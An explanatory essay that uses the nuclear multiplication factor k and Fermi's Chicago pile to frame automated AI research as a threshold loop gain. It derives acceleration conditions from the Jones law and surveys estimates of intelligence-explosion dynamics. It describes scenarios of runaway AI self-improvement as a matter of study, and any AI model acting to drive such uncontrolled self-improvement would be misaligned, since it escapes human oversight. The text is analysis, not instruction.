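# Returns to AI research as a threshold quantity like the neutron multiplication factor

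## What do a nuclear chain reaction and automated AI research have in common?

A nuclear chain reaction sustains itself when each neutron leaves, on average, at least one successor. Some economists and AI researchers think that a similar condition governs AI research, because AI systems now do part of the work that improves AI systems. Progress can speed itself up without more people or chips if each improvement leads to a larger one, but the effect fades if each leads only to a smaller one. The outcome would then depend, as with uranium, on whether a single number is above or below one. Yudkowsky (2013) compared the two in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Physicists could measure the number for uranium by 1942, but estimates for AI research are recent and rough. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, judge the feedback too weak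 at present to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

### Neutrons, generations and k

When a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus may split and release two or three new neutrons. Some of these split more nuclei, while others escape through the surface of the pile or are absorbed by atoms that do not split. A neutron generation lasts from the release of one batch of neutrons to the fissions that release the next. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts the average life of a neutron in a reactor at as little as a ten-millionth of a second, which would allow ten million generations in a second.

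The neutron multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation per neutron in the generation before. According to *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, a U.S. Department of Energy training text, the chain can continue even if many neutrons are lost, as long as each nucleus that splits supplies on average at least one neutron that splits another. A larger pile has a higher k because a smaller share of its neutrons leaks away. A cadmium rod lowers k by absorbing neutrons.

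Engineers have a name for each side of the line and for the line itself, as in the University of Idaho's *Neutron multiplication factor*, a textbook chapter. Suppose that a pile starts with 1,000 neutrons and receives none from outside:

| k | Name | Neutrons after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | subcritical | 366 |
| 1.00 | critical | 1,000 |
| 1.01 | supercritical | 2,705 |

After 1,000 generations, the subcritical pile has almost certainly run out of neutrons, while the supercritical one has about 21 million, even though their values of k differ by only 0.02. We call k a threshold quantity because it changes smoothly as the builders add bricks, but the long-run outcome changes abruptly when k passes one.

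### The Chicago pile

The first pile to reach the threshold stood in a rackets court under the stands of a University of Chicago stadium. In late 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team stacked layers of graphite bricks there, with lumps of uranium and uranium oxide in every other layer. Fermi calculated that the pile would reach the threshold between layers 56 and 57. Cadmium strips kept k below one while the crew finished the stack.

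The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) recounts the start-up on 2 December from the memories of people who were there. George Weil, a physicist on the floor of the court, drew the last control rod out in steps while Fermi watched the instruments from a balcony. At 10:37 Fermi had him pull it to the thirteen-foot mark, and pointed to where the trace on the recorder's graph would level off. A few minutes later the pen reached that spot and went no higher. Each of the next steps also produced a rise and then a plateau. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, so the neutron level in a subcritical pile settles at a steady value, which is higher the closer k is to one. Shortly before noon an automatic safety rod, which someone had set to trip too early, slammed into the pile, and Fermi sent everybody to lunch.

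In the afternoon Fermi ordered the rod pulled out another foot and told Arthur Compton, the head of the project, that the trace would now climb and "not level off". The neutron level doubled every two minutes until he had the emergency rod put back at 3:53. With every absorber out, the pile had a k of about 1.0006, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the U.S. government's official account of the bomb project.

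At k = 1.0006, a chain reaction needs about 1,155 generations to double, which would have taken about a tenth of a second in that pile if fission released all its neutrons at once. It took two minutes because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons are delayed. Fragments of the split nucleus emit these as they decay, often seconds later, while the rest, called prompt neutrons, are released immediately. Yudkowsky notes that prompt neutrons alone gave the Chicago pile a k of 0.9946, so the chain would have died out without the delayed ones. Because the chain needed delayed neutrons to grow, it grew slowly enough for a person to control it with a rod. Once prompt neutrons alone bring k to one, which happens here at an overall k of about 1.006, the chain can grow too fast to control by hand. Fermi's pile was about a tenth of the way from k = 1 to that threshold.

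### From Good's machine to Yudkowsky's question

The idea of a chain reaction in intelligence predates any system that could take part in one. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

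Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His definition implies that the machine can build a better one, but not how much better, or how much better the one after that will be. In a pile with a k of 0.99, neutrons also make more neutrons, but the chain reaction still dies out. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection in economic terms, arguing that even if machines can do all the research, an explosion might not follow if new ideas become harder to find or the loop runs short of something else it needs.

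The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the proportionality thesis. In the 2012 wording that Yudkowsky quotes, an increase of δ in the intelligence of systems of a certain class yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems that they can design. If the first gain is ten points on some scale of intelligence and every gain passes on in full, each new generation of machines adds another ten points, and the total gain grows without limit. If only nine tenths of each gain passes on, the gains run 10, 9, 8.1 and so on, and the total never exceeds 100. If half passes on, the total never exceeds 20. The thesis also assumes a scale on which one generation's gain can be compared with the next, whereas physicists could count neutrons.

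Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned the premise into an open quantitative question about how much more thinking power one gets by using thinking power to create larger, faster or better-designed minds. He calls this unknown "returns on cognitive reinvestment". In *New report*, a blog post announcing the work, he asked more simply whether the process will "die out or blow up". He then describes three positions, each with its metaphorical k.

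In an "intelligence fizzle," k is below one. The argument for this outcome is that, for most problems computer scientists have studied, steady gains in performance take exponentially more computing power. An AI that does work w to improve itself would then gain only log(w). If it reinvests that gain, it gets log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the sequence is 6.908, 6.915, 6.915, so reinvestment adds almost nothing after the first round. In Yudkowsky's scenario for this outcome, engineers build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies accomplish only a little more than one, humans remain cheaper for most skilled work, and daily life changes little.

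If k is slightly above one, the result is "intelligence combustion". The evidence for this scenario is the world economy, in which a great many intelligent people reinvest their discoveries and growth is roughly exponential, without collapsing or running away. On this view, running intelligence on silicon need not change that pattern, and a single AI would contribute little compared with seven billion people. Growth would pick up gradually as AI labour became cheaper. Yudkowsky attributes something like this view to the economist Robin Hanson, but adds that Hanson had not confirmed it. The change would be gradual only in a relative sense, since Hanson forecast a world economy that doubles in somewhere between a month and a year, compared with about fifteen years at the time.

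In an "intelligence explosion" proper, the prompt k is well above one. "Prompt", a term carried over from the nuclear pile, means here that the AI can reinvest its gains at once, without waiting for anybody to build a chip factory. Yudkowsky defends this scenario by appealing to evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains do not seem to have become exponentially harder to produce, though he concedes in a footnote that this is grossly oversimplified. Humans have also never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves faster neurons or better brain circuitry, whereas an AI could rewrite its own software or get more servers.

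That last case combines two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that each round of improvement more than replaces itself, and the second is that the rounds are short. If each round had to wait for a new factory, it would take years even if k were high. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his cases are crude, and describes them as points along a spectrum that reduces several independent dimensions to one.

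His vocabulary also needs correcting. He calls a pile with k above one "critical" and reserves "supercritical" for a prompt k far above one. Engineers call a pile critical when k is exactly one and supercritical when k is any higher. Their usage is clearer because it separates a steady chain reaction from a growing one.

Yudkowsky uses the pile as a simple process to start from on the way to a complicated one, not as an argument by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. A rational agent that meets an obstacle will look for a way around it, whereas uranium bricks will not push out a cadmium rod that someone has inserted, so he thinks the problem is closer to economics than to physics. He also does not expect anyone to match the precision of Fermi, who understood neutrons well enough to say which foot of cadmium rod, once withdrawn, would make the reaction self-sustaining. Nobody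 understands the space of possible thinking programs nearly as well, and Yudkowsky hopes at most to learn whether reinvestment fizzles or runs away.

### Why a record of past levels is not enough

The best reason to discuss the pile, even if it proves nothing about AI, is that it shows how people can foresee an event without precedent. In every pile before December 1942, the neutron level had risen and then settled. The rises grew larger as the Chicago pile approached its full size, but no one could have told from the readings alone after which layer the level would no longer settle. Fermi knew from the theory of k that there had to be such a layer, and he knew what to measure to find out how far off it was. Yudkowsky observes that if Fermi had simply trusted the pile to go on behaving as before, students at the University of Chicago would have been in danger.

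Forecasts of AI progress face the same difficulty. Human engineers produced the familiar trend in which computing speed doubles every eighteen months, and they think no faster now than they did fifty years ago. If the engineers were programs running on the computers they design, an equally naive calculation would have the next doubling take eighteen months, the one after it nine, then four and a half, and speed would become infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky believes that the trend depended on the engineers and will change if they do, though he does not believe the details of this forecast. Economists call this kind of warning the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who pointed out in 1976 that an observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment had shifted once the central bank changed its policy.

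Hanson gave a good reply, arguing that new abstractions are easy to invent and that people should trust only those that have already proved useful in familiar cases. Nobody can measure how difficult the next chip will be to design the way anyone can count transistors.

The history of the pile gives Hanson some support. By December 1942 the physicists had tested the theory of k on thirty smaller piles below the threshold, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Even then, their advance estimates of k were too low. The pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for, according to the U.S. government. Fermi's accurate forecast came later, when he combined the theory with readings from the unfinished pile. The example is therefore evidence for trusting theories that have already been tested against measurements, but not for trusting a k for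 AI research that nobody has measured.

### What one would have to measure

In a chain reaction, neutrons produce neutrons, so k is a simple ratio. But AI research uses people, AI systems and computer time to produce better software. Economists relate such different inputs and outputs using an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output for a one per cent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. For example, if one per cent more fertiliser raises a harvest by half a per cent, the elasticity is 0.5.

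The relevant output here is software efficiency, which is how much AI capability a fixed amount of computing power yields. Researchers usually measure it by the computing power developers need to train a system to a given level of performance. When that requirement halves, software efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

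The input is research effort, which combines the work of human and AI researchers with the computing power they use for experiments. Better software can raise research effort because the same chips can then run more AI researchers, or more capable ones. More research effort produces better software. The true counterpart of k is the strength of this feedback loop, which depends on two elasticities: how strongly research effort responds to better software, and how strongly software quality eventually responds to more research effort.

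## At what point would automated research sustain its own acceleration?

To turn the two elasticities into a threshold, we need an equation for how research effort becomes progress. The usual choice is the Jones law of motion, which the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe productivity growth in a whole economy. Economists have since applied versions of it to computer hardware, agriculture and medicine, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software. With A for software efficiency and E for research effort, the law is:

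(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) E^λ

The left-hand side, g, is the growth rate of software efficiency. The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and A has risen fourfold, the same effort yields half the growth rate. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort raises the growth rate at a given moment. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort yields only twice the growth rate, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes", and a meta-analysis that Erdil and colleagues cite found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind.

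Suppose a lab wants to keep g, the growth rate of software efficiency A, steady. Each doubling of A makes further progress harder by a factor of 2^β, and each doubling of effort speeds it up by a factor of 2^λ. One doubling of effort therefore offsets λ/β doublings of A. This ratio is the return to research, r. If r is 0.4, effort has to rise almost sixfold for each doubling of A. If r is 1.2, effort has to rise by a factor of about 1.8, and if r is 3.6, by a factor of about 1.2.

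### When AI systems do all the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a post by a research institute that tracks trends in AI, treats research effort in this case as the stock of computing power, c, times the efficiency of the software running on it:

E = cA

Whenever software efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research. The lab needs 2^(1/r) times as much to keep g steady, which is less than twice as much if r is above one and more than twice as much if r is below one. So the threshold is at r = 1. (The equation leaves out the computing power that experiments use, and Epoch AI warns that it may overstate the feedback for that reason.)

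The Jones law gives the same answer in three steps, along with the speed. First, take logarithms of both sides:

ln g = ln θ − β ln A + λ ln E

Next, differentiate with respect to time. The rate of change of ln A is g itself, and θ drops out because it is constant:

d(ln g)/dt = λ × (growth rate of E) − βg

Finally, because E = cA and c is fixed, E grows at the same rate as A, which is g. Since λ = βr, this leaves:

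d(ln g)/dt = λg − βg = β(r − 1)g

If r is below one, the growth rate g falls more slowly as it gets lower, so it never reaches zero. Software efficiency still rises without limit, but as a power of time instead of exponentially. If r is exactly one, g stays constant and growth is exponential. If r is above one, g rises at an increasing rate, and in the model A becomes infinite after a time of 1/(β(r − 1)g₀), where g₀ is the initial growth rate. Well before then, real software would presumably reach some limit on what the chips can do. Epoch AI calls the outcome for r above one "foom" and the outcome for r below one "fizzle", using the analyst Ajeya Cotra's names.

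Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, works through the same logic without calculus. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double software efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the next 18, so progress slows. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months. The doubling time stays constant if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last. In terms of the Jones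 law with λ = 1, r is about 0.63 in the slowing case and about 1.7 in the accelerating case.

### When AI systems do part of the research

Full automation is a special case. More generally, research effort also grows because labs hire people and buy chips. Call the growth from these outside inputs s, and write η for the effort elasticity, the response of research effort to better software. Effort then grows at the rate s + ηg. Putting this into the second step of the derivation gives:

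d(ln g)/dt = λs − β(1 − G)g, where G = rη

The term λs is the contribution from outside the loop. If we set s to zero, the equation is the same as before, except that G replaces r. Progress therefore accelerates by itself only if the loop gain, G, exceeds one. Even when the return to research is high, G can stay below one if better software adds little to research effort. G equals r only when η = 1, as in Epoch AI's model of full automation.

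The condition can also be written as η > 1/r, which shows how strong the AI contribution must be. At r = 3.6, η only has to exceed 0.28, so acceleration could sustain itself while people still did much of the work. At r = 1.2, η must exceed 0.83. At r = 0.4, it must exceed 2.5, so full automation in Epoch AI's sense would not be nearly enough. An η above one is possible in principle if better software makes the AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous.

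Cunningham and colleagues derive the same condition slightly differently. They split η into two factors, how strongly AI capabilities respond to better software and how strongly research effort responds to better capabilities. They call η alone the "loop gain", so their loop gain is a different quantity from G. They define acceleration by whether g would be higher at a higher level of A with outside inputs held fixed. This excludes growth driven by outside inputs, which can make g rise for a while even if G is below one, for example after a lab starts hiring faster.

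Dividing by β assumes that β is positive, meaning that ideas get harder to find. If they got easier to find, progress would accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers and no AI. According to Cunningham and colleagues, evidence from industries as different as agriculture and semiconductors clearly shows that ideas get harder to find.

### How G differs from k

G and k both have a threshold of one, but k determines whether the number of neutrons rises or falls, while G determines whether the growth rate of software efficiency rises or falls. Below one, a chain reaction dies out, but software efficiency keeps rising even if outside inputs don't grow, though its growth rate falls. At exactly one, the number of neutrons stays constant, while software efficiency grows exponentially if outside inputs are constant.

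The two also compound differently. Each neutron generation multiplies the population by k. In the Jones model, the counterpart of a generation is a doubling of A. With constant outside inputs, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(β(G − 1)) rather than by G. That factor is above one exactly when G is, but it is usually closer to one than G is.

One lab's lead over another, however, does die away below the threshold, which makes it a closer match for the neutrons than software efficiency is. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a "recursive reproduction number" that equals G when the elasticities are constant, and applies it to small improvements on top of an existing course of progress. If one of two identical labs finds a trick that puts its software one per cent ahead, the better software gives it a little more research effort, but the lab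 has also used up an idea and faces slightly harder problems. Its lead grows if G is above one, but if G is below one the lead shrinks with every doubling of A, even as both labs keep improving.

### Why crossing the threshold does not settle the speed

Knowing that G has passed one is not enough to tell whether to expect an upheaval in two years or in twenty. The table illustrates this with three values of r that roughly span the estimates from past software progress. The example assumes that AI systems do all the research, so G = r, and that software efficiency initially triples every year, so g₀ = ln 3, or about 1.1 a year. The value of λ, 0.5, is purely illustrative. All the figures are calculations from the model, not forecasts.

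| r | Each doubling of A multiplies g by | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Model reaches infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.59 | 9.9, 16.7, 28.1, 47.2 | never |
| 1.2 | 1.06 | 7.4, 6.9, 6.6, 6.2 | about 11 years |
| 3.6 | 1.28 | 6.7, 5.2, 4.1, 3.2 | about 2.5 years |

At r = 1.2 the field is above the threshold, but an observer would struggle to notice. Software efficiency rises by a factor of 3.2 after one year and about 11 after two, compared with 3 and 9 without acceleration. At r = 3.6, the two-year factor is about 79. For this reason, Burtsev warns that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a field has crossed the threshold.

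λ and the initial growth rate matter as much as r. If λ were 1 instead of 0.5, every time to infinity in the table would halve, because a given increase in effort would immediately have a stronger effect. Forethought expects that full automation would quickly cut the doubling time of AI software from about six months to perhaps a month or two, because the chips that had trained the new system could run a huge number of copies of it. This jump would raise g without changing G. If the first doublings took only about a month, the case with r = 1.2 and λ = 0.5 would reach infinity in about 17 months instead of 11 years.

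Software can also improve a great deal during a fizzle if the starting rate is high. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year, which Forethought very roughly compares to the current yearly gain from software, better chips and higher spending combined. These figures ignore stepping on toes, which in effect assumes that λ = 1.

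In the Chicago pile, delayed neutrons slowed a reaction that was already above the threshold. The time it takes to build and deploy a new model could do the same for AI. Burtsev includes this delay in his model and finds that it limits the speed of growth without moving the threshold. If labs put in more and more effort without shortening the development cycle, a small lead grows at most by a factor of G per cycle. In that extreme case, G compounds with each development cycle as k does with each neutron generation. If G were 1.2 and a cycle took six months, a lead would need at least about 23 months to double, however many chips the lab had. With a fixed delay, A also cannot become infinite in finite time, because each cycle adds only a finite amount of progress. Forethought argues, however, that more efficient training would let labs shorten the cycle.

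### What could move the threshold

The Jones law treats λ as a constant, so doubling research effort speeds up progress by the same factor however much effort there already is. With λ = 0.5, about a billion times as much effort would cut the doubling time of software efficiency from seven and a half months to ten minutes. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds this kind of extrapolation implausible. He argues that no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes with today's tools, because they have to identify, build and test improvements in sequence. In AI research, some computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are only useful if they avoid repeating each other's work.

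Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much effort research can absorb at once, which rises as the tools for dividing and coordinating work improve. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. An r above one is then still necessary for an explosion, but no longer sufficient. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably lead to an explosion. He notes that AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their records. But hardly anyone has studied how fast the ceiling rises, so it is hard to say how much difference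 this makes.

Other feedback loops make the condition easier to meet. The derivation held hardware fixed, but better AI also earns money, which can buy more chips. Erdil and colleagues model a simple economy in which output pays for capital and capital does the research. Growth there diverges in finite time if r + α is above one, where α is the elasticity of output with respect to capital. If α were 0.3, an r above 0.7 would be enough. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines economic loops with loops between different fields of research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5 per cent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. That result is little evidence about a software intelligence explosion, which by definition has to happen on fixed hardware, but it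 means that a software loop below one would not rule out explosive growth.

Labs also learn from one another, and Burtsev shows that a field can be above the threshold even if every lab in it is below. Suppose two identical labs each have a loop gain of 0.6 from their own improvements and another 0.5 from the other lab's improvements. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a loop gain of 1.1. Someone measuring only one company could therefore miss that the industry had crossed the threshold.

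### Automation, acceleration and explosion

Cunningham and colleagues separate three events that people often call "recursive self-improvement". The first is that AI can do research on its own at least as well as human researchers and at the same cost. They call this automatability rather than automation because labs might still employ people, for instance if regulation required it. The second is self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs, and this requires G to be above one. The third is an intelligence explosion, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Others use "intelligence explosion" more loosely. Forethought's software intelligence explosion, for example, only requires progress to keep accelerating on fixed hardware, and Forethought expects physical limits to end it eventually.

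Any of the three can occur without the next. With r = 0.4, progress in the model keeps slowing after full automation if hardware is fixed. Acceleration can also begin before full automation. With r = 3.6 and η = 0.5, G is 1.8 even though software improvements raise research effort only half as much as they would under Epoch AI's assumption. Acceleration need not lead to infinity, because r and η can both fall as software improves. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of model training that it is good at until the remaining parts limit overall progress. A spurt could still matter a great deal. In the example with r = 3.6, software efficiency has risen 79-fold after two years, six months before the model reaches infinity, and that gain would be the same even if G fell below one the next day.

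## Is the return to research one well-defined number?

The return to research, r, is not one well-defined number by itself, because its value depends on how one measures software. Two researchers can study the same lab, make no mistakes and still report different values. The loop gain, G, doesn't have this problem, but its value depends on which feedback loops one counts and can change as software improves.

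### Why r depends on the yardstick and G does not

Suppose that each year a lab's research effort doubles and the computing power it needs to train a system to a given performance falls to a quarter of what it was. Both rates are constant, which economists call a balanced growth path. On such a path, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

One economist measures software efficiency by the computing power needed to train a model to a given performance. By this measure, efficiency doubles twice a year, so r is 2. A second economist measures it by how small a model can be and still reach that performance. Training takes computing power roughly in proportion to the size of the model times the amount of data, so if developers scale the two together, a quarter of the computing power means a model half the size. Efficiency then doubles only once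 a year by the second measure, so r is 1.

Both economists are right, because the feedback also depends on how much research the better software adds. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that a model half the size costs half as much to run. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. This doubling of research effort takes one doubling of A by the second economist's measure, so η is 1, and two by the first's, so η is 0.5, but both get a G of exactly 1.

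In general, replacing A with A^c multiplies the growth rate of software by c. The Jones law still holds, with λ unchanged and β replaced by β/c. This multiplies r by c and divides η by c, so the c cancels in G = rη. Forecasts also stay the same, because β(G − 1)g has the same value under either measure. The measure of research effort is just as arbitrary. Replacing E with E^c divides r by c and multiplies η by c.

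Cunningham and colleagues make a related point about AI capabilities, which link software to research effort in their version of η. They measure capabilities by the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. On this measure, a 1 per cent gain in software efficiency raises capabilities by about 6.5 per cent. If they used the exponential of a tenth of the index instead, capabilities would rise by about 0.65 per cent, but each per cent of capability gain would add ten times as much research effort, so η would not change.

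Taking the logarithm of an efficiency measure distorts the return more than raising it to a power does. Each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of points to the ECI, so if software efficiency grows exponentially on fixed hardware, the index rises by a steady number of points a year. Its percentage growth rate therefore falls, even though efficiency is still growing at the same rate. Erdil and colleagues note that it may be unclear whether a given efficiency measure X, its logarithm log X or its exponential exp(X) should stand for A in the Jones law. They choose the version that eventually grows exponentially when research effort does. Without such a rule, "accelerate" is ambiguous, and using G instead of r does not help. Only the most extreme outcome is the same on all three scales, because if A becomes infinite on some date, so do log A and exp(A).

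### From efficiency to research labour

A published value of r therefore can't be compared with 1 without a value of η on the same yardstick. Much of the data on software progress concerns either training efficiency (the first economist's yardstick) or sample efficiency (how few examples a system needs to learn a task). Epoch AI's formula for full automation, E = cA, converts such figures directly into research effort, which assumes that η is 1.

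That assumption could be wrong in either direction. Halving the cost of training a system doesn't necessarily halve the cost of running it, which may not fall at all if the system just learns from half as many examples. But a lab can also spend the savings on training a more capable system, which might be worth more than a second copy of the old one.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a simulation of what might follow full automation, measures software by the research labour it supplies. Software doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher. A gain in speed or ability also counts as a doubling if it speeds up AI progress as much as doubling the number of copies would. This definition sets η to 1, apart from an allowance for experiments, but the difficulty then lies in converting the data on training efficiency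 into copies.

If the lab holds ability fixed and only runs more copies, Forethought estimates that a fourfold gain in training efficiency lets it run two to four times as many, which puts η between 0.5 and 1 in terms of training efficiency. The gain looks larger if the lab trains a more capable system instead. Forethought estimates that each doubling of training efficiency is then worth 2 doublings in the number of copies, a figure between the roughly 1.7 suggested by toy machine-learning experiments and the roughly 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity.

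These differences are large enough to reverse the conclusion. If r, measured by training efficiency, is exactly 1, then G is 0.5 with the lowest of these conversions and progress fizzles, while with the highest G is 2.5 and progress explodes.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has estimated the conversion over a much larger range of effective compute (computing power times software efficiency). Forethought cites his estimate that a millionfold increase might give a lab 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. The increases in number and speed multiply to 4,000, which corresponds to an η of only about 0.6. For η to reach 1, the gain in ability would have to be worth another factor of 250.

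If η is 2, as in Forethought's conversion, a millionfold improvement in software has to equal a trillionfold increase in copies, so the gain in ability would have to be worth a factor of 250 million. This is conceivable, since one strong researcher may be able to do what no number of weak ones can. But nobody has observed anything like it, and a conversion that holds for one doubling of software may not hold across the roughly twenty doublings in a millionfold improvement.

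### Which loops belong to the system?

Even after choosing the measures, one has to decide what the system includes. This choice first affects r, which compares progress with the research behind it. Erdil and colleagues give the example of chess programs, where the relevant input could be the few people who work on the best programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count can grow much faster because it starts from a smaller base. If the narrow count doubles every year and the broad one every three years, the broad count gives a value of r three times as high.

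Sometimes there is no sensible boundary around the research to count. In a passage that Erdil and colleagues quote, the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors explain that they left the falling price of light out of their study of research productivity because they did not know how to count all the research behind it. Better generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed.

The boundary also determines which feedback loops count towards G. Software research on fixed hardware has one loop, but better AI may also help to design better chips, which in turn help software research. In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Davidson and colleagues represent such loops with a feedback matrix, a table of how strongly each technology speeds up progress in every other. According to Cunningham and colleagues' account of the paper, progress accelerates by itself when the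 matrix's dominant eigenvalue exceeds one.

The idea is easier to follow if the entries are loop gains. The table below uses invented figures, and "pays for" in it means the improvement that the extra research effort eventually produces.

| A one per cent gain in | pays for a gain in software of | and a gain in chip technology of |
|---|---|---|
| software | 0.7 per cent | 0.6 per cent |
| chip technology | 0.5 per cent | 0.4 per cent |

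Neither technology can sustain an acceleration alone. A one per cent gain in software leads to a further 0.7 per cent, then 0.49, and so on towards zero, and gains in chip technology shrink even faster. But if both improve by one per cent and each helps the other, the next gain in software is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 per cent, where the 0.5 comes from better chips. The next gain in chip technology is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 per cent, where the 0.6 comes from better software. Software and chips then gain 1.34 and 1.12 per cent in the following round, and 1.50 and 1.25 per cent in the one after.

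The two gains soon settle into fixed proportions and grow by about 12 per cent per round. The factor 1.12 is the dominant eigenvalue of the table and corresponds to G for a single loop. When two technologies each fall short of one on their own, this factor exceeds one if the product of the cross-links is larger than the product of the shortfalls. Software falls short by 0.3 and chip technology by 0.6, so the product of the shortfalls is 0.18. The product of the cross-links is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30, so the pair is above the threshold. If better chips did nothing for software research, the product of the cross-links would be zero and the pair could not sustain an acceleration, however much software helped chip design.

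Measuring either technology in different units changes the cross-links but not their product, so the eigenvalue, like G, doesn't depend on the units. Davidson and colleagues scale their entries differently and get a different eigenvalue, but theirs crosses 1 at the same point.

The system can also include the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues work out the case in which AI raises output and output pays for more chips and data. Three contributions then have to add up to more than one:

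- the software loop
- a loop in which output pays for the chips and data used in training
- a loop in which output pays for the computing power used in research

The training loop can run even without progress in software. "Output" can mean a country's GDP or the revenue of a single AI company.

Cunningham and colleagues expect these larger loops to be slower, and testing their wider condition would require estimating five more elasticities. Each added loop can only raise the eigenvalue, so asking whether AI research has passed "the" threshold makes little sense without saying which loops are included.

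### How physicists define k

Physicists have a similar problem with k. A neutron released in the middle of a pile has more successors on average than one released near the surface, because it is less likely to escape. Slow neutrons also split uranium-235 more readily than fast ones. The average number of successors therefore depends on which neutrons are included.

The neutron transport equation solves this problem. It balances the neutrons gained and lost at every point in a reactor, for every energy and direction of travel. In most reactors, gains and losses would not balance exactly if the neutron population held steady, so physicists define k as the number by which they would have to divide the neutrons from fission to make them balance. This number is the dominant eigenvalue of the equation. After enough generations, the neutrons settle into the same pattern across the reactor, whatever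 pattern they started in, just as the gains in software and chip technology settled into fixed proportions.

The neutron multiplication factor also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Two pieces of enriched uranium that are each subcritical can be supercritical side by side, because neutrons that leak from one enter the other. But a reactor has a physical edge, and an engineer can calculate how many neutrons come back across it, while AI research has no comparable edge.

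At low power, k also stays almost the same as the neutrons multiply, because one neutron hardly affects what happens to another. Better software, by contrast, changes the problem the next round of research has to solve.

### Why G can fall after it passes one

G can fall again because the elasticities behind it can change as software improves. The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect are an example. Suppose that training a system takes two steps, each of which costs 50 units of computing power, and that AI research improves only the second. As the second step gets cheaper, it makes up a smaller share of the total, so halving its cost again matters less. The loop gain falls in proportion to that share. In this example it starts at 1.2:

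| Times the cost of step two has halved | Total cost | Share of step two | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% | 1.20 |
| 1 | 75 | 33% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 62.5 | 20% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 56.25 | 11% | 0.27 |

The loop gain drops below one before the second step becomes twice as efficient. Training as a whole can become at most twice as efficient, however good AI becomes at this step. A new spurt can start only if AI also begins to speed up work on the first step.

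A natural limit can also end a spurt. If the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip use 50 per cent of its capacity, improving them can at most double the speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes more, such as designing a new kind of model. If so, the first spurts may come in areas where improvements alone can't produce much overall progress.

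Even if AI could improve every step, software would eventually run into a limit. No program will ever let a pocket calculator think as well as an expert. Forethought places the limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the software of the first fully automated AI lab, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The estimate has two parts:

- **From AI to human learning: 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.** Forethought takes a human lifetime of learning to require about 10^24 arithmetic operations and assumes that training the first such AI would require 10^28. That is a gap of four orders, and the range allows for uncertainty in both figures.
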